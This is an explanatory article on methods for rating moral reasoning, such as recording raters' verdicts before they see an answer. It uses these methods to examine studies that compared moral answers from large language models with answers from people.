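# Prior-first and verdict-blind protocols for rating moral reasoning

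## Why high ratings of a moral answer may only show agreement

Prior-first and verdict-blind protocols for rating moral reasoning keep raters' opinions of a case separate from their assessment of an argument about it. Under a prior-first protocol, raters record their own view of the case before they see any answer. Under a verdict-blind protocol, raters grade the reasoning without knowing which conclusion it supports. Most of the methods come from psychology, education research and the study of peer review. They are relevant to artificial intelligence because researchers now ask people to rate the moral answers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and use the ratings to decide whether the models reason well.

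A moral answer has two parts. The verdict is the conclusion about what someone should do, or about which act is right or wrong. The reasoning is the set of considerations offered and how they are weighed to reach the verdict. Suppose Lena learns that her closest friend's fiancé has been unfaithful. Answer X is that she should tell her friend, who is about to make a commitment based on a false belief and can still choose to go ahead once she knows. Answer Y is that she should not tell her, because the fiancé is the one who owes the confession and Lena may know only part of the story. The verdicts are "tell her" and "don't tell her", and the rest is reasoning. Someone could give the same verdict as X with almost no reasoning, by saying only that honesty is always best.

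Now a researcher asks a panel to rate the reasoning in X. The panel scores it highly, and the researcher concludes that X is well reasoned. That conclusion does not follow if many of the raters already thought Lena should tell and gave X credit for saying so.

Mistaking agreement for good reasoning matters most when a panel's ratings are used to estimate what people would endorse after reflection. If raters reward an answer for reaching the verdict they already held, their ratings reflect opinions that the argument did not influence. The average of many such ratings is close to an opinion poll on Lena's dilemma, even though it is labelled as a measure of reasoning.

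### A simple model of a rating

It helps to write down what goes into a score:

rating = quality + agreement effect + style and other influences + noise

Quality is how well the reasoning identifies, weighs and connects the considerations that bear on the case. This is the term the researcher wants.

The agreement effect is the difference in rating that comes from sharing the answer's verdict, with the quality of the reasoning held fixed. A rater shares the verdict if it matches their prior verdict, the one they held before reading the answer. In the simplest version, raters add a fixed amount, *A*, if the verdicts match and nothing if they differ. Real raters will vary, and someone with a strong conviction about infidelity may shift a score further than someone with a mild one. The definition leaves open whether scoring this way is irrational.

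Style and other influences include length, fluency, vocabulary, tone and the rater's beliefs about the author. Noise is everything else, such as misreadings, fatigue or one person's habit of never giving top marks. Noise has no consistent direction, so it averages out as the panel grows, while the other terms remain.

In an invented example, 70 of 100 raters think that Lena should tell and 30 think that she should not. X and Y are equally well written, and the reasoning in each is worth 4 points on a seven-point scale, but raters add 1 point when they share the verdict. X then gets 5 from the 70 raters who agree with it and 4 from the other 30, an average of 4.7. Y gets 4 from the 70 and 5 from the 30, an average of 4.3. The gap arises only because more raters share X's verdict. If Y's reasoning were better, worth 4.3 points to X's 4, Y would average 4.6 and still rank below X.

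More generally, if a share *p* of the panel holds X's verdict and everyone else holds Y's, agreement adds *A*(2*p* − 1) to X's lead. This amount is zero when the panel splits evenly and grows as the split becomes more lopsided. Recruiting 10,000 raters from the same population would not change it. Recruiting from a population in which most people think Lena should keep quiet would reverse it, and Y would appear better reasoned even though both answers were the same as before.

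Forced choices can make the problem worse. If the panel must pick the better answer when X and Y are equally good, even a small agreement effect settles each rater's choice. With no noise, X wins 70 to 30, which looks decisive.

### Studies that compared human and machine answers

In 2023 and 2024, several groups asked people to compare moral answers from LLMs with answers from humans. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested, so the scores are out of date. The study designs are still instructive because anyone could rerun them on a current model and would face the same ambiguity, which is that a high rating may only show that the rater agreed with the answer.

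Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000) proposed a comparative Moral Turing Test, in which judges compare a machine's moral answers with a person's and the machine passes if its answers are judged at least as good. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used a modified version of this test. The researchers collected explanations from 68 philosophy undergraduates of why ten acts, ranging from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. They kept one student answer for each act and paired it with an answer from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model. Then 286 US adults read the ten pairs side by side, unaware that a machine had written half of the answers. For each pair, they answered ten questions, such as which response was more rational or which author was more virtuous, by choosing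 one response, the other, or neither.

Raters favored GPT-4 overall. On a scale from −10 (the rater chose GPT-4 on every pair) to +10 (the human on every pair), the median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality, and −1 for both trustworthiness and virtue. Compassion showed no difference.

One of the ten questions was "Which response do you agree with more?", and there too the median was −2. Aharoni and colleagues describe no question about the raters' own verdicts before the passages appeared. They asked about agreement while raters could see both answers, placed that question in random order among the questions about quality, and averaged all ten items into one score for overall quality. Agreement makes up only a tenth of that score, so removing it would change the average little. The bigger problem is that agreement may also have influenced the other nine ratings. Raters who favoured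 the computer on one item tended to favour it on the rest (Cronbach's alpha, an index of how closely items move together, was 0.82 out of a possible 1). This pattern could arise because raters saw real quality in every respect, or because they liked one answer for any reason and rated it higher on every item.

Opinion had also influenced the earlier selection of student answers. Two trained raters chose the answers, and one of their five criteria was how far they agreed with each one.

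Even so, agreement with the verdict cannot explain the whole result. In the robbery pair, which the paper prints in full, both passages call the act wrong. A rater who also thinks it wrong agrees with both verdicts, so if that rater still "agreed more" with one passage, the difference came from its reasons or its wording. The preference for GPT-4 was also stronger for moral transgressions such as robbery and arson than for breaches of convention such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. People disagree much more readily about conventions, so if verdicts drove the preference, it would more likely have been stronger there.

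*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The Ethicist column in the New York Times, on real dilemmas that divide people. The main figures here come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first study, 501 US adults rated explanations from GPT-3.5-turbo as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than explanations from other people. They also agreed with the model more often, though the differences were small. In the second study, 900 raters assessed advice on 50 dilemmas without knowing that some of it came from a machine. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but the two did not differ significantly on nuance.

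The Decoder reports agreement as an outcome of the first study, alongside the ratings, and mentions no step in which raters gave their own verdict before reading. Asking whether advice is "morally correct" is also almost the same as asking whether the rater shares its verdict. Someone who thinks that Lena should tell will find X more morally correct than Y, however well Y is argued. Nuance is arguably the item closest to reasoning quality, and it is the one on which the model had no advantage. That may be chance, but it is what one would expect if the model led partly because raters liked its verdicts.

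Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected to using crowd ratings here at all. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he argued that evaluators who read quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. A columnist who thinks harder may reach surprising verdicts more often, and a panel that favors answers it agrees with would rate him lower for them.

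Garcia, Qian and Palminteri's design in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024 preprint; final version, *A moral Turing test*, 2026) comes nearest to separating verdict from reasoning. The researchers put 60 scenarios to 30 people and two models of the GPT-3.5 family, and each response had a yes-or-no judgment and a written justification. Then 230 new participants, who knew that some responses came from an AI, read about 45 responses each. For each one, they said whether they thought a human or an AI had written it, whether they agreed with the judgment, and whether they agreed with the justification.

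Garcia and colleagues were right to ask the second and third questions separately, but in the analysis they averaged the two answers into a single score: 1 for agreement with both, 0.5 for agreement with one, and 0 for agreement with neither. A rater who rejects the verdict but accepts the argument for it gets 0.5, and so does a rater who likes the verdict but finds the argument poor. The score therefore doesn't distinguish between these two raters, who are the most informative in the sample.

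Timing is a further problem, because participants judged the verdict after seeing the justification. Some will have already held the verdict, while others may have been persuaded as they read. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five, and that its advice influenced users' own conclusions. An agreement question that comes after the answer therefore mixes the rater's prior verdict with the answer's persuasive effect. If a good argument persuades a rater, her agreement is partly a result of the answer's quality, and a researcher who subtracts that agreement as bias will subtract some of the quality too.

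In the study by Garcia and colleagues, participants agreed more with the models' responses than with human ones in "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. When the models were considered separately, only the newer one, davinci-003, showed a significant advantage, and it endorsed such sacrifices less often than the human respondents did. Participants tended to reject justifications with words like "lives" and "save", which are used to argue for the sacrifice, and to accept those with the word "murder". Davinci-003 may have received more agreement simply because it gave the popular verdict more often. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not classify the responses by moral position and that this makes it hard to separate the effects of moral alignment and language.

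### The style objection

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the ratings to a different factor, writing style. On this view, raters mistook GPT-4's style for moral superiority, so the result is weak evidence about its moral reasoning.

Aharoni and colleagues tried to reduce the differences in length and style between GPT-4's answers and the students'. GPT-4's first answers were much longer, so they capped the model at 600 characters. They also corrected grammar in both sets and cut phrases such as "In my opinion". The model's passages still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. When participants later learned that a machine had written one passage in each pair, 70% named word choice as a difference between the two, and 70% named length. These answers describe how people told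 the sources apart, so they do not show that length or vocabulary raised the quality ratings. But Aharoni and colleagues concede that style and content may be hard to separate even in principle, since readers use word choice to infer how good a thought is.

Some evidence counts against the crudest form of the objection. Garcia and colleagues found that length and typing errors helped participants guess who had written a response but did not reliably predict whether they agreed with it. But agreeing with a response is different from rating its quality, and a yes-or-no question may miss small effects.

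Another approach is to match the style in advance. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) includes a pilot, with data from autumn 2023, in which GPT-4 received one of Appiah's replies as a model for its prose and then answered 20 dilemmas from his column. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. They rated the two sources about equally useful on a seven-point scale. Raters who had to choose between the two preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The online recruits accounted for most of that lead, at 59.6%, while the business students were almost evenly split. One sample reply controls only weakly for style, and Terwiesch told Scientific American that a skilled persuader can convince people that the advice is good. Matching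 the prose also doesn't control for verdicts. The raters saw each dilemma together with the advice and judged how useful the advice was, so those who preferred GPT-4's advice could still have been favoring what it recommended.

### Hiding the source leaves the verdict in view

Most of these experiments used source-blinding, which means that raters do not know who or what wrote the answer. This precaution is worth taking because Garcia and colleagues found that participants agreed less with responses they believed to be machine-written, whether or not a machine had written them. In a second experiment with 642 participants, Meincke and colleagues found that naming the sources raised the share who preferred the human expert's advice from 46.3% to 53.2%, enough to change which side had the majority.

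In the rating model, source-blinding removes one of the "other influences", the rater's beliefs about the author. It does not change the agreement effect, because the verdict is in the text. A rater who thinks Lena should keep quiet can see that X recommends the opposite, no matter who wrote it.

The blinding in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment worked very well. Only seven of the 286 participants suggested a non-human source when asked who had written the passages, and more than half thought undergraduates had written them. But all the participants could tell from each passage whether its author thought the act was wrong.

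## What reasoning quality means, and whether agreement is a bias

Whether the agreement effect is a mistake depends on what raters are grading, and raters told to "rate the quality of the reasoning" must decide much of that for themselves.

### Four things a rater may be grading

A rater may be grading support, meaning how far the reasons, if true, count in favour of the verdict. A rater can judge this while doubting every premise. In Lena's case, answer X's main reason is that the friend has a false belief about her fiancé, which does favour telling her. "Lena has known her friend for nine years, so she should tell her" offers much weaker support, even if Lena has known her that long.

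Acceptability concerns the premises. Answer X assumes that the friend doesn't know about the affair. If she found out in March and forgave her fiancé, that premise is false and X fails on acceptability, even though its reasons would support the verdict if they were true. Answer Y relies on the moral premise that the fiancé is the one who owes the confession, and more facts about the affair won't settle whether to accept it.

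A rater may also check whether the answer covers the considerations that matter and weighs them sensibly. X does not mention that Lena may have misread what she saw. Y mentions this but not how soon the wedding is. An answer could cover every consideration and still weigh them absurdly, for instance by treating an awkward dinner as no less serious than a marriage entered into under a false belief.

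Reasoning is persuasive if readers come to accept its verdict. A moving story about a cousin's divorce might persuade more readers than X while giving them less reason to agree. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, points out that researchers who pretest arguments on a group of people learn which ones the group finds strong, but not whether the group is right.

Reasoning quality here means how well an answer identifies, weighs and connects considerations. It includes support, coverage and weighing, but not persuasiveness. It also includes factual premises, since an answer that gets the facts of the case wrong has failed to identify what matters. Moral premises are harder to classify. A rater who thinks Lena should tell will often reject the premise that only the fiancé owes a confession, and if she marks Y down for that premise, her prior verdict has affected the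 score through a criterion that looks neutral.

Researchers in computational argumentation, who build software to analyse arguments, have divided these criteria more finely. In 2017, Wachsmuth and colleagues drew 15 dimensions from the literature on argumentation: an overall score, three main dimensions and 11 narrower aspects. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) describes the three main dimensions, and the table shows how they apply to Lena's case.

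| Dimension | What it covers | A question to ask about X |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logic) | Whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it | Is the friend's false belief enough reason for Lena to speak? |
| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | Persuasive power, through credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness and arrangement | Does X sound like advice from someone who cares about the friend? |
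| Reasonableness (dialectic) | Contribution to settling the debate, including the rebuttal of counterarguments | Does X deal with the worry that Lena knows only part of the story? |

Cogency combines support with acceptability, so a low score for Y could mean that its premises don't lead to its verdict or that the rater doesn't believe them. The wording of the instructions can reduce the second problem. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces expert guidelines under which a premise is acceptable if the rater rationally thinks it true or sees no reason to rule out that it may be true. A rater can accept Y's premise on those terms without believing it. None of the 15 dimensions is specifically about weighing, which is a serious gap for moral answers, and a rater would have to fit it under sufficiency.

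Raters also have trouble telling so many criteria apart. The expert annotators in Lauscher and colleagues' pilot studies found the narrower aspects hard to distinguish, so the researchers kept only the overall score and the three main dimensions and turned the rest into guiding questions. Even then, experts and crowd workers agreed poorly on posts from debate forums. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.14 for cogency and 0.21 for reasonableness. Agreement was much better on posts from a question-and-answer site, between 0.42 and 0.53, but moral dilemmas probably have more in common with the debates. Rubrics that list the considerations an answer should cover give raters something more definite to check.

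### The case for calling it a bias

The argument that the agreement effect is a bias has five steps.

1. A score for reasoning quality should depend only on how well the answer identifies, weighs and connects considerations.
2. A prior verdict is a fact about the rater. X contains the same words and the same inferences whether or not its reader already thought that Lena should tell.
3. Two raters who apply the same standard to X should therefore give it the same score, whatever they thought beforehand.
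4. If their scores differ because one shares X's verdict and the other does not, at least one score depends on something other than quality.
5. This dependence favours the rater's own side each time, so it is a bias and not noise.

Scientists claim to judge research by much the same standard. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, describes the sociologist Robert Merton's norms of science, which include judging work by impersonal criteria and putting prejudices aside. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that scientists endorse such norms but that their ratings depart from them.

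In a laboratory experiment, Koehler gave advanced science students weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then had them judge research reports of high or low quality. The students rated reports higher when the reports agreed with their new beliefs, and the difference was larger among students with strong beliefs. Because the issues were fictitious, the students could have had little personal stake in them.

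He then surveyed practising scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception (ESP). The details here come from a blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013). Koehler sent a report of a hypothetical telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists, 38% of whom replied, and 131 sceptics, 30% of whom replied. The reports varied in whether the result favoured ESP and in how sound the methods were, including how the experimenters randomised and whether the judges were blind. Both camps gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with them. The effect was stronger among the sceptics, though the blog post calls that difference only marginally significant. Because about two thirds of the scientists did not reply, the survey is a poor guide to the size of the effect among scientists in general.

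Someone with good grounds for thinking telepathy impossible also has good grounds for suspecting that an experiment which found it went wrong. The sceptics' result may therefore be less embarrassing than it looks for people who pride themselves on rigour.

### The case for letting the verdict count

That thought can be turned into an argument that the agreement effect is sometimes reasonable.

1. Good reasoning reaches the right verdict more often than poor reasoning does.
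2. A rater can have good grounds, before she reads an answer, for thinking that a certain verdict is wrong.
3. Reading an answer does not reveal all its flaws. Careful readers can miss an omission or a misjudged weight.
4. A verdict she has grounds to think wrong therefore gives her some reason to suspect a flaw that she hasn't found, and to score the reasoning lower.

If a teacher knows that a sum comes to 12 and a student's working ends in 14, she knows there is an error before she finds it. On this view, a rater's prior verdict is both a fact about her and a summary of what she knows about the case. The analogy is imperfect because the teacher has the right answer, while Lena's rater has an opinion.

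The best-known defence of this kind of inference is in Gerber and Green's *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (1999). They imagine a supervisor who has reviewed an employee's work, spoken to a dozen co-workers and concluded that the employee is doing badly. One last co-worker then reports that the employee is very capable. The supervisor has no prior reason to trust this report less than the others, but can sensibly conclude that the co-worker is a poor judge or saw the employee on an unusually good day.

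Their formal version uses Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability that says how far new evidence should change a belief. If someone's best estimate of a quantity is μ and new evidence puts it at *x*, the revised estimate is

μ + (*x* − μ) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

where σ₀² measures how uncertain the person was beforehand and σ₁² how unreliable the evidence is. Suppose the supervisor rates the employee 20 out of 100, the last report implies 80, and the report is four times as uncertain as his own estimate. He should move a fifth of the way, to 32. He still thinks the report is far too generous, so he can call it unconvincing even though he has given it its due.

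Gerber and Green point out that "unconvincing" can mean that a study used a poor method or that its conclusion seems false. Their analysis covers only the second meaning. Koehler's scientists, however, were judging the quality of the research. So were the 94 people in Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, who stated a belief about a study's outcome and then rated its methodology more positively if the result matched that belief. The supervisor doesn't know how the last co-worker formed his opinion, so he has to guess at its quality from its conclusion. But Koehler's scientists could read about the method, just as Lena's raters can read the reasoning.

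### How much the verdict should count

Suppose that exactly one of the two verdicts on Lena's dilemma is right. Good reasoning reaches the right verdict 80% of the time and poor reasoning 50% of the time. The rater is 90% sure that Lena should tell. Before seeing an answer, the rater thinks its reasoning is equally likely to be good or poor. The rater then learns the answer's verdict but not its reasoning.

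A well-reasoned answer can agree with the rater because both are right or because both make the same mistake. A poorly reasoned answer agrees with her half the time, whether or not she is right.

- Chance of agreement if the reasoning is good: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
- Chance of agreement if the reasoning is poor: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50
- Probability of good reasoning, given agreement: 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 60%
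- Probability of good reasoning, given disagreement: 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 34%

So she should expect X's reasoning to be better than Y's before reading either, which means an agreement effect can arise without wishful thinking.

She should also become less sure of her own verdict. If the answer says that Lena should keep quiet, the rater's confidence that Lena should tell falls from 90% to about 83%. This drop corresponds to the supervisor's move from 20 to 32. It distinguishes a Bayesian rater from a stubborn one, who would mark Y down but stay at 90%.

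Reading the reasoning should reduce the effect. Suppose she studies the answer and finds features that are nine times as likely in good reasoning as in poor, whichever verdict the reasoning supports. Her probability that the reasoning is good rises to 93% if the answer agrees with her and 82% if it doesn't. The gap is then 11 points, less than half what it was. If she could judge the quality perfectly, there would be no gap.

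The Bayesian defence therefore works best for raters who learn little from the text, which makes the size of the effect in a recent set of experiments hard to justify. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes experiments in which Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann showed people arguments about political claims. Good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but whether an argument fitted their own beliefs mattered roughly three times as much. For that to be rational, they would have to treat the conclusion as a very strong clue to quality or learn surprisingly little from reading the evidence. People in a pretest could tell the good arguments from the bad when they saw them side by side.

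The defence also depends on what the researcher asks. Hahn describes a Bayesian measure of argument strength based on how much an argument should change someone's belief, and some versions factor out the person's starting belief. Suppose one reader gives 9 to 1 odds that Lena should tell and another gives 1 to 9. Both might judge that X's reasons double the odds. The first reader goes from 90% to 95% and the second from 10% to 18%, so they still disagree about Lena but agree on how strong X's reasons are. MacCoun similarly argues that a Bayesian may bring her own prior belief to a question, but that this doesn't entitle her to read the evidence itself as stronger or weaker.

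MacCoun allows one more legitimate reason for raters to disagree, which applies to yes-or-no decisions. A rater who must pass or fail an argument needs a threshold, and it should reflect how serious each kind of error is. Because Lena cannot take back what she tells her friend, a rater might think that passing a bad argument for telling is three times as serious as failing a good one. The rater should then pass it only if the probability that it is well reasoned is at least 75%. For an argument against telling, the rater might consider the two errors equally serious and require only 50%. The rater could then give X and Y the same 60% probability of being well reasoned, but pass only Y. A graded scale avoids this problem because raters don't have to choose a cutoff.

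Raters who mark down the other side can also be defended without relying on the verdict as a clue. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people examine arguments against their beliefs for longer, look harder for ways to refute them and judge them weaker as a result. Some of the flaws they find will be real. MacCoun recounts an experiment by Michael Mahoney in which reviewers who disliked a manuscript's results were more likely to notice a real mistake in it. A rater who rejects Y may therefore be right to mark it down, and the raters who need correcting may be those who agreed with Y and read it too quickly. But if the rater who rejects Y reads X less closely, her scores still don't give a fair comparison between the two.

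### Why even a rational effect makes ratings circular

Suppose every rater is a perfect Bayesian who reports her probability that the reasoning is good. Suppose also that the panel splits 70 to 30 in favour of telling, as in Lena's case, and that each rater is 90% sure of her view. If the raters know only the verdicts, they give X an average of 52% and Y an average of 42%.

If a researcher then cites the 10-point lead as evidence that Lena should tell, the argument is circular. The lead exists only because most of the panel already thought she should. The researcher is using the raters' opinion, presented as a finding about reasoning, to support that same opinion.

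Comparisons between reasoners have the same problem. Suppose two language models reason equally well over 50 dilemmas, each of which splits the panel 70 to 30. If one model gives the majority's verdict in 40 cases and the other in 25, then with the same averages as before, the first scores 50% and the second 47%. The difference comes entirely from how often each model agrees with the majority.

The split also suggests that the raters are overconfident. If panels divide 70 to 30 over many dilemmas, at most 70% of the prior verdicts can be right, so raters shouldn't always be 90% sure. Philosophers have written a lot about how people should respond to such disagreement. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, considers two people who have the same evidence and arguments but reach different conclusions. If a rater lowered her confidence to 70% to match the split, her probability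 of good reasoning would be 55% for an answer that agreed with her and 43% for one that didn't, so her agreement effect would be about half as large but would not disappear.

It can still be reasonable to use the verdict for other purposes. Someone choosing which adviser to trust should use everything she knows, including whether an adviser's conclusions seem right. But a researcher who wants to know whether reasoning is good independently of its conclusion needs to keep the conclusion out of the score. Doing so doesn't imply that the raters are irrational.

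### Testing for motivated reasoning

It is difficult to find out whether raters are rational. A rater who dismisses Y because she wants Lena to tell behaves much like one who has good grounds for thinking Y wrong. Gerber and Green argued that most studies claiming to show biased learning were inconclusive or compatible with Bayes' rule. They noted that Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the president had mostly risen and fallen together between 1953 and 1988. Bartels (2002) replied in *Beyond the Running Tally* that party loyalty does shape how people perceive political figures and events, and used a Bayesian model himself to isolate the bias.

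Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, study the problem by looking at the order in which people receive information. A Bayesian who learns two facts should end up with the same belief whichever comes first, but a motivated reasoner may not. Motivated reasoners who learn early which side they want to win can pay less attention to whatever counts against it, and may not go back to information they have already passed over.

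In their first study, 1,500 US Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot propositions. For each proposition, they saw politicians from one party supporting it and politicians from the other opposing it, and they read a short argument for or against it. Little and Nunnari randomized which came first. Participants rated an argument about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when it matched their own leaning. They were also about 12 points more likely to support a proposition when their own party's politicians did. Seeing the politicians before the argument did not increase the politicians' influence on support. The estimated effect was a slight decrease, and the data ruled out an increase of more than about one point.

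The second study, also with 1,500 people, left out the politicians. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to write an argument for or against each proposition. When participants learned their side only after reading the background information, those arguing for the proposition ended up about 7 points more favourable to it than those arguing against it. When they learned their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12 points. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning may arise mainly when people argue, and less when they only evaluate.

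Their null result does not show that the 10-point gap in the ratings of arguments was rational, because the order test measured support for the propositions and they ran no such test on the ratings. They also acknowledge that motives would produce no order effect if they had already shaped people's starting beliefs. The task itself is a practical worry for rating studies, since raters who must first write a defence of their own verdict are closer to the participants who had to argue than to those who only evaluated.

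### Answers that defend something monstrous

Thoughtful people disagree about Lena's case, which makes it fairly easy to separate the quality of the reasoning from the verdict. Now suppose the question is whether a town should drive out a family whose religion the neighbours dislike. One answer is yes, on the grounds that 400 residents would feel more at ease, only five people would suffer, and the right act is the one that pleases the most people.

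The conclusion follows from the premises, and the factual premises may be true. The answer mentions the family's suffering, so it would earn some credit on a simple checklist of considerations. But its weighing is monstrous, because it treats a family's expulsion as a small harm next to the comfort of its neighbours. A rater judging whether the weighing is right cannot avoid judging the verdict too, because the verdict follows almost directly from the weights.

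A rater could grade something narrower, such as whether the answer openly states how much weight it gives each consideration and applies those weights consistently. She wouldn't need a view on the verdict to do this, but a fanatic's answer would score well if it met both criteria.

The Bayesian argument is strongest here. Suppose good and poor reasoning are equally likely at the outset, and that good reasoning leads to a verdict this bad 1% of the time and poor reasoning 20% of the time. The verdict alone then lowers the probability of good reasoning to about 5%. If the text also has features nine times as likely in good reasoning as in poor, the probability rises only to 31%, so a rater who ignored the verdict would be ignoring her strongest evidence.

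Certainty doesn't reliably show which verdicts deserve this treatment, though. Many people in slave-owning societies would have found the case for abolition outrageous, and with the same arithmetic they could have dismissed its reasoning almost unread. It is better to record the objection to the verdict as a separate score, which others can dispute, than to include it in the grade for reasoning. Raters can still compare two answers that defend the same monstrous verdict. The verdict counts against both equally, so any difference between their scores must come from something else, such as one of them contradicting itself.

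## Recording the rater's verdict before the answer is shown

When two answers reach opposite verdicts, a researcher who wants to compare their reasoning needs to know which raters already agreed with each verdict. The most direct way to find out is to ask raters for their own verdict before showing them either answer.

### The procedure

1. Present the case alone. Raters read about Lena, her friend and the fiancé, with no answer and no hint of what other people think. The case should include every fact that the answers mention. If raters learn only from X that the wedding is three weeks away, the date may change their verdicts even if X's reasoning does nothing.
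2. Take a verdict on a graded scale, for example a slider from −50 (Lena should definitely keep quiet) to +50 (she should definitely tell). Ask separately how confident the rater is.
3. Put other material in between, such as verdicts on unrelated cases, or let a day pass.
4. Show the answer, without reminding raters of their first verdict.
5. Take the quality rating.
6. Take the verdict again, on the same scale.

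The graded scale lets people show that they have no clear view. Wolff (2026) asked for decisions on a 100-point scale in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg. When two advisers disagreed about a submarine dilemma, about 10% of participants chose the exact midpoint. A yes-or-no question would have forced them to pick a side, and a researcher would then have counted them as agreeing or disagreeing with the advice when they were neutral.

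Confidence needs its own question because raters can think that Lena should definitely tell and still admit that they may have overlooked something. People who are confident in their judgment tend to discount advice, according to research summarised in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*. Confidence should also affect the quality rating, because a Bayesian rater who is surer of her verdict shows a larger agreement effect. Recording confidence lets a researcher check for this pattern, although stubborn raters might produce a similar one.

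Strong opinions may help people grade arguments. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) used signal detection analysis, which measures the ability to tell good arguments from bad ones separately from a general tendency to give high marks. Participants with stronger beliefs were better at telling the arguments apart. The result depended on the method of analysis, so it justifies recording how strongly raters hold their views but not recruiting partisans.

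The second experiment in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) is a good model for the third step. Participants gave a verdict on a test dilemma mixed in with five others. They then asked a chatbot two questions of their own, read its advice on one of the other five dilemmas and answered that dilemma again before returning to the test dilemma. By then they were used to answering a question twice and had little reason to single out the test dilemma. The extra material also makes it harder to remember a slider position and repeat it to be consistent.

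A longer gap gives verdicts more time to drift for reasons unrelated to the answer. Some raters should therefore go through the whole sequence without seeing any answer to Lena's case. If their verdicts move by 8 points on average, in either direction, then a movement of 8 points among the other raters is not evidence that X persuaded anyone.

Raters grade the reasoning before they give a second verdict because someone who has just recorded a change of mind may want to justify it with a high score. Landes and colleagues asked for the verdict first, which made sense because they were mainly studying persuasion.

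### How an answer changes who counts as agreeing

Suppose a rater, Noor, thinks Lena should keep quiet and puts the slider at −20. She then reads X and finds its point about the friend's false belief a good one, so she gives the reasoning 6 out of 7, and her second verdict is +15. A researcher who asked for her verdict only at the end would see that she agrees with X and rates it highly, but couldn't distinguish her from a rater who had always thought Lena should tell and gave X credit for saying so.

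A few raters like Noor can make an agreement effect appear where none exists. Suppose 100 raters, 50 on each side, ignore the verdict when they grade. On each side, 20 find X's reasoning strong and give it 6, and the other 30 give it 4. The 20 opponents who gave it 6 also change their minds about the verdict.

| When the researcher asks for the verdict | Average from raters who agree with X | Average from raters who disagree | Apparent agreement effect |
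|---|---|---|---|
| Before X | 4.8 (50 raters) | 4.8 (50 raters) | 0 |
| After X | 5.1 (70 raters) | 4.0 (30 raters) | 1.1 |

The late question yields an effect of more than a point, although nobody gave X any credit for its verdict.

Raters can also move away from an answer's verdict. A rater who thought Lena should tell may find X so badly argued that they begin to doubt that view. If they are asked for their verdict only after reading X, they are recorded as an opponent who gave a low mark, which makes the false effect even larger.

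Asking people afterwards what they used to think is unlikely to solve the problem. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl report in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* that users underestimated how much the chatbot's advice had swayed them. Noor might sincerely say she had always leaned towards telling.

### How far advice moves verdicts

How much this matters depends on how many raters' verdicts an answer changes, and by how much. The three experiments by Landes and colleagues, all with UK participants, give some idea of both.

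In Study 1, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six everyday dilemmas before giving a verdict. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Half of the participants always read altruistic advice, such as keeping the promise to the uncle, and half always read egoistic advice, such as taking the extra money. GPT-4o wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher. Participants who read egoistic advice gave verdicts about 13 points more egoistic, on a 100-point scale, than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference.

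Participants also rated the quality of the advice, giving the altruistic advice 78.9 out of 100 and the egoistic advice 39.2. This may be because most people favoured the altruistic options and marked down advice that opposed them. But the egoistic advice may also have been worse. For example, its advice about the laptop included the claim that the uncle would probably see the broken promise as a smart financial move, which seems unlikely.

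Study 1 can't separate these explanations because Landes and colleagues recorded every verdict after participants saw the advice. Random assignment shows that the advice changed verdicts on average, since the two groups should have started with similar opinions. It doesn't show which participants changed their verdicts, so a researcher can't tell who already agreed with the advice.

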